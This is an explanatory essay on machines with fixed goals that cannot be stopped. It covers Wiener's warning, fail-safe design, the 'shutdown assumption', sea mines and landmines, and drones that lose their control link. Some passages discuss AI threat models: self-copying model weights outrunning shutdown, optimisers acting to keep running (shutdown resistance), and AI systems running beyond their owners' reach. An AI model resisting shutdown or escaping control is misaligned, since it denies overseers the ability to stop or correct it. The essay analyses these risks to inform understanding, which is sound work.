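# Autonomous machines that cannot be switched off: how a fixed goal becomes dangerous once control is lost

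## What it takes to stop a machine

An autonomous machine carries on with a task without a person directing each step. Examples include thermostats, sea mines, drones on autopilot, computer worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) and AI agents (AI models that run in a loop with tools and take many actions towards a task). Each has a fixed objective, meaning a goal or rule that the machine keeps following whatever its operators later want. This is usually not a problem, because the task ends or somebody presses a button. It becomes a problem when the operators change their minds, or discover that they set the wrong goal, and cannot stop the machine.

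### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described this difficulty in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener argued that a machine can escape its makers' control without being cleverer than they are. If it acts faster than they can follow, they understand what it is doing only after it has finished, just as a driver can see a danger and brake too late to avoid hitting a wall. He therefore rejected the belief, comforting to people at the time, that a machine must always stay open to human interference because nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

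Stopping a machine depends more on information than on strength, a distinction Wiener illustrated with a medical example. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up, because the limbs send back no signals about their position. People in charge of a fast machine may likewise have a working switch but lack the information to use it in time. Wiener warned that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

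Wiener illustrates the problem with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away and nearly drowns before the master returns. Wiener's point is narrower than the usual moral about meddling. The master's library may well contain a charm to stop the broom, but the boy might drown before he found it. Wiener added a more ordinary and plausible case, in which the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

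Wiener concluded from this that if people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A wrong goal is a nuisance when people can interrupt the machine, but the less they can interrupt it, the more exactly right the goal has to be at the start. Four years later, in an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener gave a military example, in which a computer working to some formal criterion of victory might win the war "technically" and destroy everything.

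Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program had learned to beat him, objected in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, barring the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's by rules. The warning still stands even if nearly all of this is true. The broom has no will either, and the boy is drowning because it did exactly what he told it to do.

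### What can end a machine's activity

The simplest way for a machine to stop is through a termination condition, a built-in rule that ends its activity when, for example, a time limit is reached, a task is complete or a budget is exhausted. An oven timer works this way. Wiener's bottle factory had no termination condition, and even a crude rule like "stop when the warehouse is full" would have saved the owner. A termination condition works when nobody is paying attention, but somebody has to think of it beforehand.

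An off switch is any means by which people can stop a running machine from outside, such as a plug in a wall, a coded radio signal, or a telephone call to whoever runs the data centre. An override lets people take over or correct the machine without stopping it, as when a driver turns the wheel against a lane-keeping system. In many settings an override is more useful, since a car that shuts down on a motorway is not much safer than one that drifts out of its lane.

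Off switches and overrides both depend on a command channel, the link through which orders reach the machine. If that link breaks, neither works, and what happens next depends on what the designers set the machine to do when it loses contact.

A machine also stops when its battery or fuel runs out, which limits the harm it can do, provided it cannot recharge or refuel itself. Destroying it from outside can fail, although people tend to think of this as the one method that cannot. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Rushkoff (1998) recalls the scene in Walt Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse takes an axe to the runaway broom and every splinter becomes a new small broom. Destruction works well when there is only one machine, but if the machine copies itself, an attack that leaves any piece working only delays it.

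Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault or a lost signal puts the machine in a harmless state. In a gas water heater, for example, the pilot flame warms a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that turns heat into a small electric current. That current holds the gas valve open against a spring. If the flame goes out, the current stops and the spring shuts the valve, even if nobody notices.

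Some of the cash boxes that security couriers carry soak the banknotes in permanent ink if a thief forces the box or the courier fails to deliver it within a set time. This is a fail-deadly design, in which a fault, an attack or the loss of an expected signal triggers a destructive action, here the ruin of the money. It deters thieves because overpowering the courier does not prevent the ink from being released. However, a flat tyre that delays the courier can also ruin the money.

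Cutting the command channel is another way to stop a fail-safe machine, but it triggers a fail-deadly one. Many machines are neither, and keep following their last instruction when the channel goes silent. Switching a machine off is not always safe, either. A water heater is safe without gas, but an aircraft that loses its engines in flight is dangerous because it can't stay in the air for long.

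### The shutdown assumption

A common reply to worries about dangerous machines, and AI in particular, is that somebody can always unplug them. This reply depends on what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls the shutdown assumption: people notice the danger in time, the danger sits in parts they can reach, and stopping those parts does no greater harm than leaving them running. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that the reply is correct in many settings, since the owners of a model that runs on known hardware can disconnect it.

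Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain that runs from detecting a problem to understanding it, deciding what to do and intervening. These steps can overlap, and a good design can skip some of them. A household fuse cuts the current without anyone understanding what is wrong with the wiring, and an automatic limit on a computer system can likewise act on a warning sign before its operators have an explanation. But where a stop depends on somebody recognising the danger, slow or unreliable detection can leave an otherwise effective mechanism unused, as in the ataxia Wiener describes.

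Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Copies of a program may be running in several countries, and their outputs may feed other automatic systems, in which case switching off one machine does not stop the activity. Even a complete stop does not undo what the machine has already done, such as a payment that a bank has sent on its instructions.

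The condition about greater harm is the one people forget. *The Kill Switch* (Conscious Entities, 2016) recalls a colleague who held that computers could never be dangerous because one could pull the plug out, and asks what happens if the computer is running air traffic control. If it is switched off, somebody has to land the aircraft with pencil and paper. The article suggests sensible remedies: back-up systems that are dumber but adequate, and tools that people can disconnect from the central computer and work by hand. However, these cost money and decay. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an organisation can keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet be unable to intervene because it has no workable alternative left. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, simply because the staff who knew the manual procedure retire.

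Engineers may use the word "redundancy" both for a spare system that keeps an essential service going, which makes a shutdown easier, and for spare copies of the dangerous process itself, which make a shutdown harder.

These three conditions apply to each of the cases ahead, from sea mines to the AI agents of 2026. A machine can easily meet two of them and still be unstoppable because it fails the third.

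### What a delay costs

The stopping delay is the time it takes to notice a problem, plus the time to decide what to do, plus the time for the stop to take effect. For a machine that does harm at a steady rate, the arithmetic is a single multiplication:

total harm = rate of harm × stopping delay

As an example with invented figures, suppose Wiener's factory makes 10,000 unsaleable bottles a day. The owner needs 170 days to notice, 9 days to decide to stop and 1 day to run down the line, so the factory makes 1.8 million bottles over the 180 days. An off switch that halted the line instantly would prevent only the last day's 10,000 bottles. An accountant who checked the sales figures once a month would cut the noticing time to at most 30 days, the whole delay to at most 40 and the total to at most 400,000 bottles. When most of the delay comes before the shutdown begins, as it does here, a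 faster switch does little to reduce the total.

A system that copies itself follows a different rule. If every copy produces another in a fixed time, then:

number of copies = starting number × 2^(stopping delay ÷ doubling time)

If the number of copies doubles every hour and nothing limits the growth, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten hours and 16,777,216 after 24.

An hour's delay matters more the longer a self-copying machine has been running. The last hour of a 24-hour delay accounts for a twenty-fourth of the steady machine's harm, but it doubles the number of copies of the self-copying one. If each copy also does harm at the steady rate of one unit an hour, combining the two formulas gives a total of about 24.2 million units for the day, compared with 24 for a single machine that does not copy itself. Half of the 24.2 million comes in the final hour.

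The same formula explains why destroying copies delays their growth only briefly. Destroying half of them sets the growth back by one doubling time, which here is one hour. Destroying 99 per cent sets it back by about six hours and forty minutes.

No real system keeps doubling like this. After 48 hours the formula gives some 281 trillion copies, far more than there are computers to hold them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that digital copies still need computing power, memory, energy, communication and maintenance. An AI system needs a lot of computing power, so whoever copies the model weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model) still has to find hardware able to run them. If only 100,000 suitable machines existed, the formula predicts that copies would fill them within seventeen hours. In practice the last few thousand would take much longer, because most attempts to spread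 would land on machines that already held a copy, and the owners of the rest would have begun to secure them. Growth of this kind starts out close to the doubling rule and then levels off, as it has with real self-spreading programs.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that the number of copies is a bad measure of what they can accomplish, because useful work may also need local information, tools and permissions. Copies may also share weaknesses, which can help the defenders because a flaw that disables one copy may disable all of them. Defenders still need to respond quickly, because the doubling rule is most accurate in the first hours, when there are few copies to stop.

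### Carrying on and acting to keep going

In the examples so far, people have been entirely responsible for the delay in stopping the machine. The bottle factory does not hide its output from its owner, and the enchanted broom does not block the library door. Both behave the same way whether or not someone is trying to stop them, so the delay depends only on how long that person takes.

An optimiser may be different, because it searches for actions that score well on its objective instead of only following set steps. Some of those actions may keep it running, since a system that has stopped usually completes nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that continued operation, extra resources and freedom of action could all become useful to a system as means, even when none of them is its final goal, but that this depends on the system and the constraints around it. It does not follow that every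 capable AI resists intervention. There is also a formal version of the argument, and there are experiments on current models.

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by which a system prevents or delays its own shutdown. The term does not imply that the system fears death or experiences anything. The behaviour also does not prove that an optimiser is producing it, because a programmer can write an ordinary program that reinstalls itself whenever someone deletes it. Such a program persists by following fixed steps that its programmer chose.

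The owners of a machine that merely continues can shorten the stopping delay themselves, with better gauges, clearer authority and a shorter cable. A machine that acts to keep itself running is harder to stop because the delay also depends on what it does. Reports of trouble may be missing because the system has suppressed them, and a stop that worked in last year's test may not work today.

### What it means to lose control

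*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) begins with the complaint that public discussion of AI often mentions "loss of control" but seldom explains what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls whether they win an honest lottery, because they can't win it reliably, or whether the sun rises, because it will rise anyway.

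The definition of control separates the entity that sets a goal (a person, a company, a government) from the system it uses to reach that goal. A function f(g, s) takes a goal g and a system s and returns yes or no. An entity is in control of g if it has a system s available for which f(g, s) returns yes. It can therefore be in control of one goal but not another, even when the second is only a step towards the first.

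Being in control then requires four things, and control can fail at any of them.

The machine must be able to set goals and change them. A traveller who finds the road closed and refuses to take another route misses the flight, and perhaps the holiday, over a detail.

Stopping a machine requires a working control loop, in which the system repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. A lorry driver blinded by low sun cannot sense the road, a drunk driver cannot decide properly, and a driver whose brakes have failed cannot intervene.

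The system must have what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which is enough capacity to counter any disturbance from its environment. A heater that is adequate for an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard. A thermostat that measures the temperature only once a year lacks variety in time, however powerful the boiler.

Finally, the goals of the parts must be aligned closely enough with the goals of the whole. If a lorry driver steals the cargo, the delivery company has lost control of the lorry, even though the driver has excellent control of it.

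Wiener's bottle factory shows why this framework is useful. The owner's power to intervene is complete, since he can close the factory any morning he likes. But the machine's goal, maximum output, is a poor stand-in for his own goal, profit, and he learns that the two have diverged half a year late. By Chin and colleagues' definition, he lost control months earlier, even though he could have switched the machine off at any time.

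They also insist that control always depends on who is meant to have it and at what level, and that losing it need not be a disaster. A broken thermostat does not freeze the occupants to death. A lorry that skids on a wet road may straighten out and arrive on time. If the iceberg had ruptured four of the *Titanic*'s watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but the ship would have stayed afloat. It ruptured five. Even then, the loss did not affect everyone's goals equally. The company failed to carry its passengers safely to New York, but those who survived still reached America.

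This notion is deliberately broad. Chin and colleagues want it to cover people who lose control of their own aims because of AI, even when no AI has gained control of anything. They conclude that such losses are possible far below the level of superintelligence and have been for a long time. But under such a broad definition, a deadlocked parliament and a patient in a coma have lost control too. A narrower definition is more useful for machines that will not stop. In this sense, loss of control means that the people responsible can no longer stop or correct a system that is acting against their wishes. By that standard, the bottle factory's owner has been negligent but has not lost control, because one instruction to the foreman can still correct the problem. Chin and colleagues do mention a case that meets both definitions. The owners of an AI system may want to give it a new goal and find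 that they cannot even turn it off, because it is running by itself somewhere far away, or on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together and that no single operator can shut down.

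## Sea mines and landmines: weapons that outlast the order to use them

A mine is about the simplest autonomous weapon there is. It has one rule, to explode when something sets off its trigger, and usually no way to receive commands. Navies have also built mines that an operator on shore fires through a cable, and those are safe once the operator leaves. Whoever lays an ordinary mine makes every decision about it in advance, including when it should stop working, and usually sets no end date.

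### How a contact mine works

The classic contact mine is a floating steel ball filled with explosive, which a cable holds a few metres below the surface. Soft lead horns stick out of it, each containing a glass tube of acid. A ship that hits a horn bends the lead and breaks the glass. The acid runs into a battery that lacks only this liquid, and the resulting current fires the detonator. Until then the mine uses no power and has no charge to lose, so it can remain dangerous for decades.

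A horn on a contact mine registers only that something heavy has hit it, so a warship, a trawler or a ferry ten years after the armistice can set it off. Later "influence" mines respond to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure instead of contact. Their designers can set them to ignore small boats or to let several ships pass before firing, but their sensors still can't detect that a war has ended. An admiral can radio a ceasefire order to every ship in the fleet, but these mines can't receive it.

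### The one-hour rule of 1907

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies mined the waters around Port Arthur, in northern China. Some of the mines broke loose and kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the two governments had made peace. Many of the dead were Chinese, although China had been neutral in the war.

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII, on automatic submarine contact mines, is an early example of a law that requires a termination condition. Article 1 requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid it, an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed its target. In a one-knot current, the one-hour limit means an unanchored mine can drift only one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) while still dangerous. Without the limit, it could drift 24 nautical miles in a day and remain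 dangerous.

Engineers could cheaply meet the rule that anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose. In one design, the pull of the cable holds a switch closed, and if the cable breaks, a spring opens the switch and cuts the firing circuit. This is fail-safe, like the valve in a gas heater, but a heater is inspected now and then. If a mine's switch rusts shut, there is no sign of the fault until a ship hits the mine.

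The convention required drifting mines to become harmless automatically, but its rules for mines that stayed anchored were much weaker. Governments promised only to do their utmost to make these mines harmless after a limited time, and to remove them when the war ended.

It is hard to say how far navies obeyed the convention, because it seldom legally bound them. It binds the parties to a war only if all of them have joined it. Bulgaria, for example, fought in the First World War. It had signed the convention in 1907, but Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, a Dutch government record of the treaty's parties, lists no ratification. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College, concludes that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since its adoption. The treaty also covers only contact mines, not modern influence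 mines. The article nevertheless finds that the convention shaped customary law, the rules that states treat as binding whether or not they have signed anything.

### Drifting mines in the Black Sea

Loose mines are still a hazard. A Romanian military paper, *Multinational Mine Countermeasures Operation in the Black Sea*, dates the first drifting mine of the war in Ukraine to March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion. Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey at first hunted such mines separately. They agreed in January 2024 to form a joint group, which has operated since that July under a command that rotates every six months, according to Romania's Ministry of National Defence.

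By October 2026, 161 mines had been neutralised in the Black Sea, according to the Romanian ministry's figures in BlackSeaNews' *У Чорному морі з початку війни знешкоджено понад 160 хв*. Ukraine neutralised most of them and Romania nine. MarineLink's *Romania Destroys Drones Drifting Near Offshore Gas Project* (2026) instead credits Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey with more than 150. That is hard to believe, because Bulgaria's navy claims only six, according to BTA's *Bulgarian Navy Reports Fewer Drifting Mines in Black Sea* (2026), and Turkey would have had to neutralise at least 136 by itself.

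The number of mines adrift seems to be falling. The Bulgarian navy detected none in its waters from 2025 until July 2026, BTA reports. But in June 2026 the Romanian navy blew up a Russian-made mine on a beach between two seaside resorts, according to BlackSeaNews' *ВМС Румунії підірвали російську міну, яку винесло на узбережжя Чорного моря*. It was a type meant to stop landings from the sea. Its make does not establish who laid it, because Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons too.

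### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The Black Sea mines drifted away from an ongoing war. In the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf, the side that laid the mines agreed to remove them but may have been unable to.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. On 2 March, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps declared the Strait of Hormuz closed, and Iran then laid mines there. By April, American officials were telling the New York Times that Iran could not locate all of them (Chihi, 2026, *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?*). They said that crews had laid the mines haphazardly, that the records might be incomplete, and that currents might have carried some away. These officials belonged to one side of the war, so their account needs some caution. Still, Iran's foreign minister spoke of "technical constraints" on reopening the strait.

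Nobody seemed to know how many mines were in the Strait of Hormuz. Officials told CBS News that US forces had identified at least 10 (WDEF, *U.S. forces identified at least 10 mines in Strait of Hormuz*). In June the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, estimated that there were about 80 in the historic shipping lanes (gCaptain, *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes*, 2026). An interim peace deal that month made Iran responsible for removing the mines, but gCaptain reported that it was unclear how much clearing Iran had done.

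American divers eventually cleared the lanes after four months of work, often at night. The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz*, drawing on the Financial Times, explains why the work was so slow. Robots and unmanned boats with sonar first searched for suspicious objects, and then a diver might still have to swim up to the mine, attach a charge and destroy it. Binnie's *CENTCOM commander says mines cleared from Hormuz shipping lanes* reports that Admiral Bradley Cooper, the American commander in the region, announced on 28 August that the international lanes were clear.

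The admiral's announcement came about ten weeks after the peace deal. In Wiener's bottle factory, nearly all of the delay came before the owner decided to stop. With mines, the decision can take an afternoon, but carrying it out then takes months because somebody has to visit every mine.

Even then, shipping companies doubted that the whole strait was safe. A captain cannot tell a swept lane from one with a mine left in it. Emma Salisbury, a naval scholar, had told Fortune (2026) in April that laying mines wasn't even necessary, because "you just have to make people believe that you've laid mines". Iran could answer any American all-clear by announcing that the sweepers had missed some mines. *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reports that by November the Revolutionary Guards were claiming almost daily that ships had struck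 mines, and that naval experts did not believe them.

The threat was at least partly real, however. On 29 November a US aircraft destroyed an Iranian sea drone that the US military said was trying to lay new mines. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz*, notes that the strike does not prove Iran had laid any since the clearance. The US military maintained that the main routes were still clear.

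### What landmines do after a war

A landmine can explode generations after it was laid. The 2026 edition of the Landmine Monitor, a yearly count published by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, records 6,929 casualties in 2025. That is 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) from the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a charity that clears mines. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that at least 1,955 of these people died and 4,930 were injured. The count includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, so it overstates the harm from mines alone. It also leaves out cases that nobody recorded.

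Some 84% of the casualties were civilians. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, attributes just over half of the total to Myanmar, with 1,891, and Syria, with 1,602. Myanmar has a civil war in which both sides lay mines. Syria is the more telling case because its casualties rose by more than half after the main war had ended. The mines had not changed, but the Assad government fell in late 2024 and civilians began returning home across mined land that had been empty of people. The government that had laid many of the mines no longer existed, so it could neither disarm them nor hand over its maps.

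At least 65 states and other areas have confirmed or suspected contamination with anti-personnel mines, MAG reports. In June, the UN's human rights chief put the number at 58 or more, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *At least 58 states, territories contaminated by mines*. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). If all of those mines came from that land, deminers cleared about 1,400 square metres for each mine they destroyed.

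### Landmines with timers

An obvious remedy is to design mines that stop working after a set time, as ordinary mines do not. *Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 addition to the UN treaty on conventional weapons, requires this for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft, artillery or rockets, which are particularly hard to find again because nobody knows exactly where each one landed. The full text is available from the UN's mine action service (UNMAS).

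The protocol requires two mechanisms. The first is self-destruction, in which the mine blows itself up after a set time. The back-up is self-deactivation, in which a part the mine needs, such as a battery, runs out for good. Unlike the lead-horn sea mine, the landmine needs power the whole time it is waiting, so it stops working when the power runs out.

The technical annex sets reliability limits, much as launch ranges do for the charges that destroy stray rockets. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of landing. After 120 days, with both mechanisms taken together, no more than one in a thousand may still function. For 10,000 mines:

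not self-destructed after 30 days: at most 10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000

still working after 120 days: at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If self-destruction only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000, or 99%.

The benefit can be measured in mine-days, where one mine-day is one live mine in the ground for one day. In the worst case that the limits allow, no mine goes off before day 30 and no back-up works before day 120. The 10,000 mines would then add up to about 392,000 mine-days in their first year. The same number of ordinary mines would add up to 3.65 million if nobody cleared them or stepped on them. Over ten years, the mines with timers add up to little more than 1% of the mine-days of the ordinary ones. But nearly all the danger from the mines with timers falls in the first four months, when the fighting is probably still going on and people may be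 fleeing across the same fields.

These figures also assume that the mines work as the rules require after landing in mud, snow or trees. The 990 deactivated mines still contain explosive. A deminer can't tell by looking which ten of the thousand are live, so the search takes as long as if they were all live.

The protocol allows hand-placed mines to have no timers if the army marks, fences and guards the minefield. The safeguard then depends on people again, and it works for as long as the army stays.

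### Whether a timer makes a mine acceptable

The 1997 Ottawa treaty (the Mine Ban Treaty) bans all anti-personnel mines for its members, including those with timers. Its preamble, reprinted in National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, cites "severe consequences for years after emplacement". A reliable timer would address much of that objection, but not the objection that an active mine cannot distinguish a child from a soldier. Supporters of a total ban can also argue that it is easier to police than a limit on how often timers fail, which an outsider could check only by testing the mines.

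The argument for mines is that they slow down an attacker and give a small army more time. If some armies will use mines whatever the law says, it is better that the mines stop working after a set time. Governments have not settled on limits to how long even anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa treaty does not ban, should stay active. This "active life" was among the most controversial issues in talks in 2006, according to a negotiating paper from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and no agreement followed.

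Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all on or near Russia's border, have left the mine ban treaty, citing the "security situation in our region". Their withdrawals were in force by 2026. Russia never joined, and has used mines widely in Ukraine. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, and the treaty now has 162 members, ABC News reports.

The five are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so any anti-personnel mines they scatter from a distance must have timers. But a minefield meant to deter an invasion has to be in place beforehand, perhaps for years, and a mine that destroys itself within 30 days is no use for that. The army could store such mines and scatter them once an attack began, but only if it had enough warning and its launchers survived the first strikes. Otherwise it has to lay long-lived mines by hand and maintain the fences and guards indefinitely.

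Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025) finds that Ukraine uses anti-personnel mines and calls the suspension unlawful. The treaty's members promise never to use these mines "under any circumstances", and a member that is at war when its six-month notice of withdrawal runs out stays bound until the war is over.

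## Drones and rockets that lose contact with the ground

Unlike a mine, an unmanned aircraft can receive an order to stop while its radio link works. But links fail often enough that designers must decide in advance what the aircraft will do without one. Rocket engineers face the same problem at much higher speed, and their usual solution is to destroy the rocket.

### What a drone does when its link fails

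A large military drone uses one radio link to receive the crew's commands and another to send back its position and condition, usually by satellite. Most interruptions to these links last a few seconds and do no harm, according to *When drones fall from the sky*, a 2014 Washington Post investigation of 418 major crashes of American military drones. Pilots were so used to the interruptions that they seldom got nervous until one had lasted several minutes.

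Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes machines that a person supervises and can interrupt from fully autonomous ones, which nobody can interrupt in time. A supervised drone that loses its link immediately becomes fully autonomous, and what it does next depends on its default response to losing contact.

Holding, which means flying in circles until the link returns, suits a short outage. In July 2008 a control station lost electrical power while its crew was flying three Predators, a type of armed surveillance drone, over Afghanistan. When the screens came back after several minutes, two of the Predators were circling as programmed, but the third had disappeared. Holding works poorly if the link is permanently lost, because the aircraft eventually runs out of fuel and crashes wherever it has been circling.

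Many drones are set to return to base if the link to the ground stays down. This works if the navigation system is working, the drone has enough fuel, and the route home does not cross a mountain or someone else's airspace. StrategyPage's *AWOL UAV Syndrome* (2017) describes a US Army Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, that a hiker found in remote mountains about 1,000 kilometres away while the army was still looking for it. The wreck had not burned, so the Shadow had apparently flown until it ran out of fuel, and the army did not yet know why.

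A small drone can also land where it is, which is sensible over a field and less sensible over a lake or a motorway.

Carrying on with the mission is sometimes safer than any alternative. A drone halfway through its take-off run, for example, can't circle. The Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, therefore continues a take-off by itself if it is moving faster than 50 knots and no longer detects the ground station's signal. AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, explained this after an accident in June 2021. The pilot had been correcting a pull to the left when the link failed. The software continued the take-off without the correction, and the Reaper ran off the runway, hit a sign and burned. Another crew had interfered with the signal by powering up its aircraft too close to the ground antenna.

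The return of contact can be dangerous too. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a crash at Kanoya, Japan, in August 2023. A Reaper landed normally and the pilot pulled the throttle lever back to idle. Three seconds after touchdown the link failed, so the software applied full power to get the aircraft safely away from the ground. Nine seconds later it was flying again. After six more seconds the link came back and control returned to the pilot's lever, which was still at idle. The engine dropped to idle and the Reaper stalled. The pilot then pushed the lever fully forward but raised the nose too steeply, which made the stall worse, and the aircraft hit the runway 30 seconds after the link first failed.

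Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost an aircraft worth $21.5 million. The crew should have moved the lever to full power to match the software, or switched off the ground transmitter. Switching off the transmitter would have kept the link from coming back and would probably have saved the aircraft.

In more than a quarter of the drone crashes that The Washington Post examined, the link to the ground failed around the time of the accident. Loss of the link cannot have been the cause in all of them, because an aircraft whose electrical system fails also loses its radio. A designer could make a machine launch its weapons when it loses contact, an idea associated with the Soviet Perimeter system, but ordinary drones do not do this.

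### When the lost-link routine does not start

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off the operators lost contact. The Fire Scout should have returned to base, but according to FlightGlobal (2010) it veered northwest and flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) into the restricted airspace around Washington.

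The default was sensible, but a software fault kept it from running. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and the helicopter abandoned the routine. Perhaps the software treated the command as proof that the link was working. The Navy's Fire Scouts had flown about 1,000 hours without showing the fault, which is not surprising if only a signal arriving at that exact moment could trigger it.

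The helicopter was out of contact for about 20 minutes according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, or roughly 30 according to ASIS's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011). It came within about 40 miles of Washington before the operators restored the link by switching to another ground control station. They then landed it safely. Air traffic controllers knew what it was throughout, because the Navy had told them and its transponder was broadcasting the code for lost communications.

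On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of a Reaper drone during a combat mission over Afghanistan and could not easily restore the link. The Register reports that the drone failed to follow its lost-link procedure. It stayed on a course that would take it out of the country, towards Tajikistan. A spokesman told Harwood that the Air Force did not know why the operators had lost control (*USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*).

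After repeated attempts to regain control of the Reaper failed, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram airfield. The fighter's missile disabled the Reaper's engine, which ensured that the aircraft would come down in Afghanistan. Then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), the controller regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the falling aircraft into a remote mountainside. US Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) reported no civilian injuries or damage.

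Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* calls this the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone, though two Air Force crews had tried to shoot one down 53 years earlier.

### Shooting at a runaway aircraft

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a Hellcat from Point Mugu, California. The Navy had converted the wartime fighter into a radio-controlled target for missile tests over the Pacific. The Hellcat stopped responding, probably because a transmitter on the ground or a receiver in the aircraft had failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Battle of Palmdale'*. It turned towards Los Angeles, and nothing on board returned it to base or ditched it in the sea.

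The Air Force sent up two Scorpion interceptors, each with 104 small unguided rockets. According to the X-Hunters, two enthusiasts who found the wreck in 1997, a design fault in the automatic aiming system stopped the rockets from firing while the interceptors were turning, and the Hellcat was turning almost all the time. The crews decided to aim by hand, but ground staff had removed the gun sights a month before because nobody expected to need them with an automatic system. The crews fired all 208 rockets and missed.

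The rockets then landed in California and started fires that burned 100 acres (40 hectares) of brush near an oilfield and more than 350 acres (140 hectares) elsewhere, and threatened an explosives factory. It took 500 firefighters two days to control the fires. By luck, nobody was hurt, although in the town of Palmdale a fragment came through a woman's front window and ended up in a pantry cupboard, and a rocket exploded in the road in front of a teenager's car.

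After several hours, the Hellcat ran out of fuel and spiralled down into empty desert, cutting three power lines. The attempt to stop it therefore did far more damage than the aircraft did, and so failed the last condition of the shutdown assumption. This was harder to see at the time, because the Hellcat had turned towards Los Angeles more than once and nobody on the ground could tell where its fuel would run out.

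On the morning of 4 July 1989, a Soviet MiG-23 fighter lost engine power seconds after leaving an airfield near Kołobrzeg, in Poland. Placha Hetman, in *Mikojan and Guriewicz MiG-23 from Bagicz*, blames corrosion from salty water in badly sealed electrical connectors. The pilot ejected within ten seconds, 150 metres above the ground, and the engine then recovered. The jet had no remote-control equipment. Its stabilisation system kept it on course, and it climbed to about 12,000 metres and crossed East Germany, West Germany and the Netherlands without a pilot.

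One of the F-15 pilots who intercepted the MiG-23 gives his account in The National Interest's *How a Russian MiG-23 Ended Up Crashing Inside a Belgian Farmhouse* (2019). For much of the chase, four ground control agencies talked over one another on the radio and drowned out the instructions. The pilots then had to report 15 to 20 times that the jet had no pilot before the controllers believed them. They eventually received permission to fire, but only if they thought shooting the jet down would do less damage on the ground than letting it crash.

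They worried about falling debris, because an aircraft that glides down in one piece is fairly predictable, while a missile would scatter the wreckage. Lille lay ahead, so they agreed to fire before the city limits if the MiG looked likely to get that far. They watched how fast it was sinking, judged that it would fall short, and held their fire. The MiG, which had run out of fuel after almost 70 minutes, hit a house near Kortrijk, in Belgium, about 900 kilometres from its airfield, and killed an 18-year-old.

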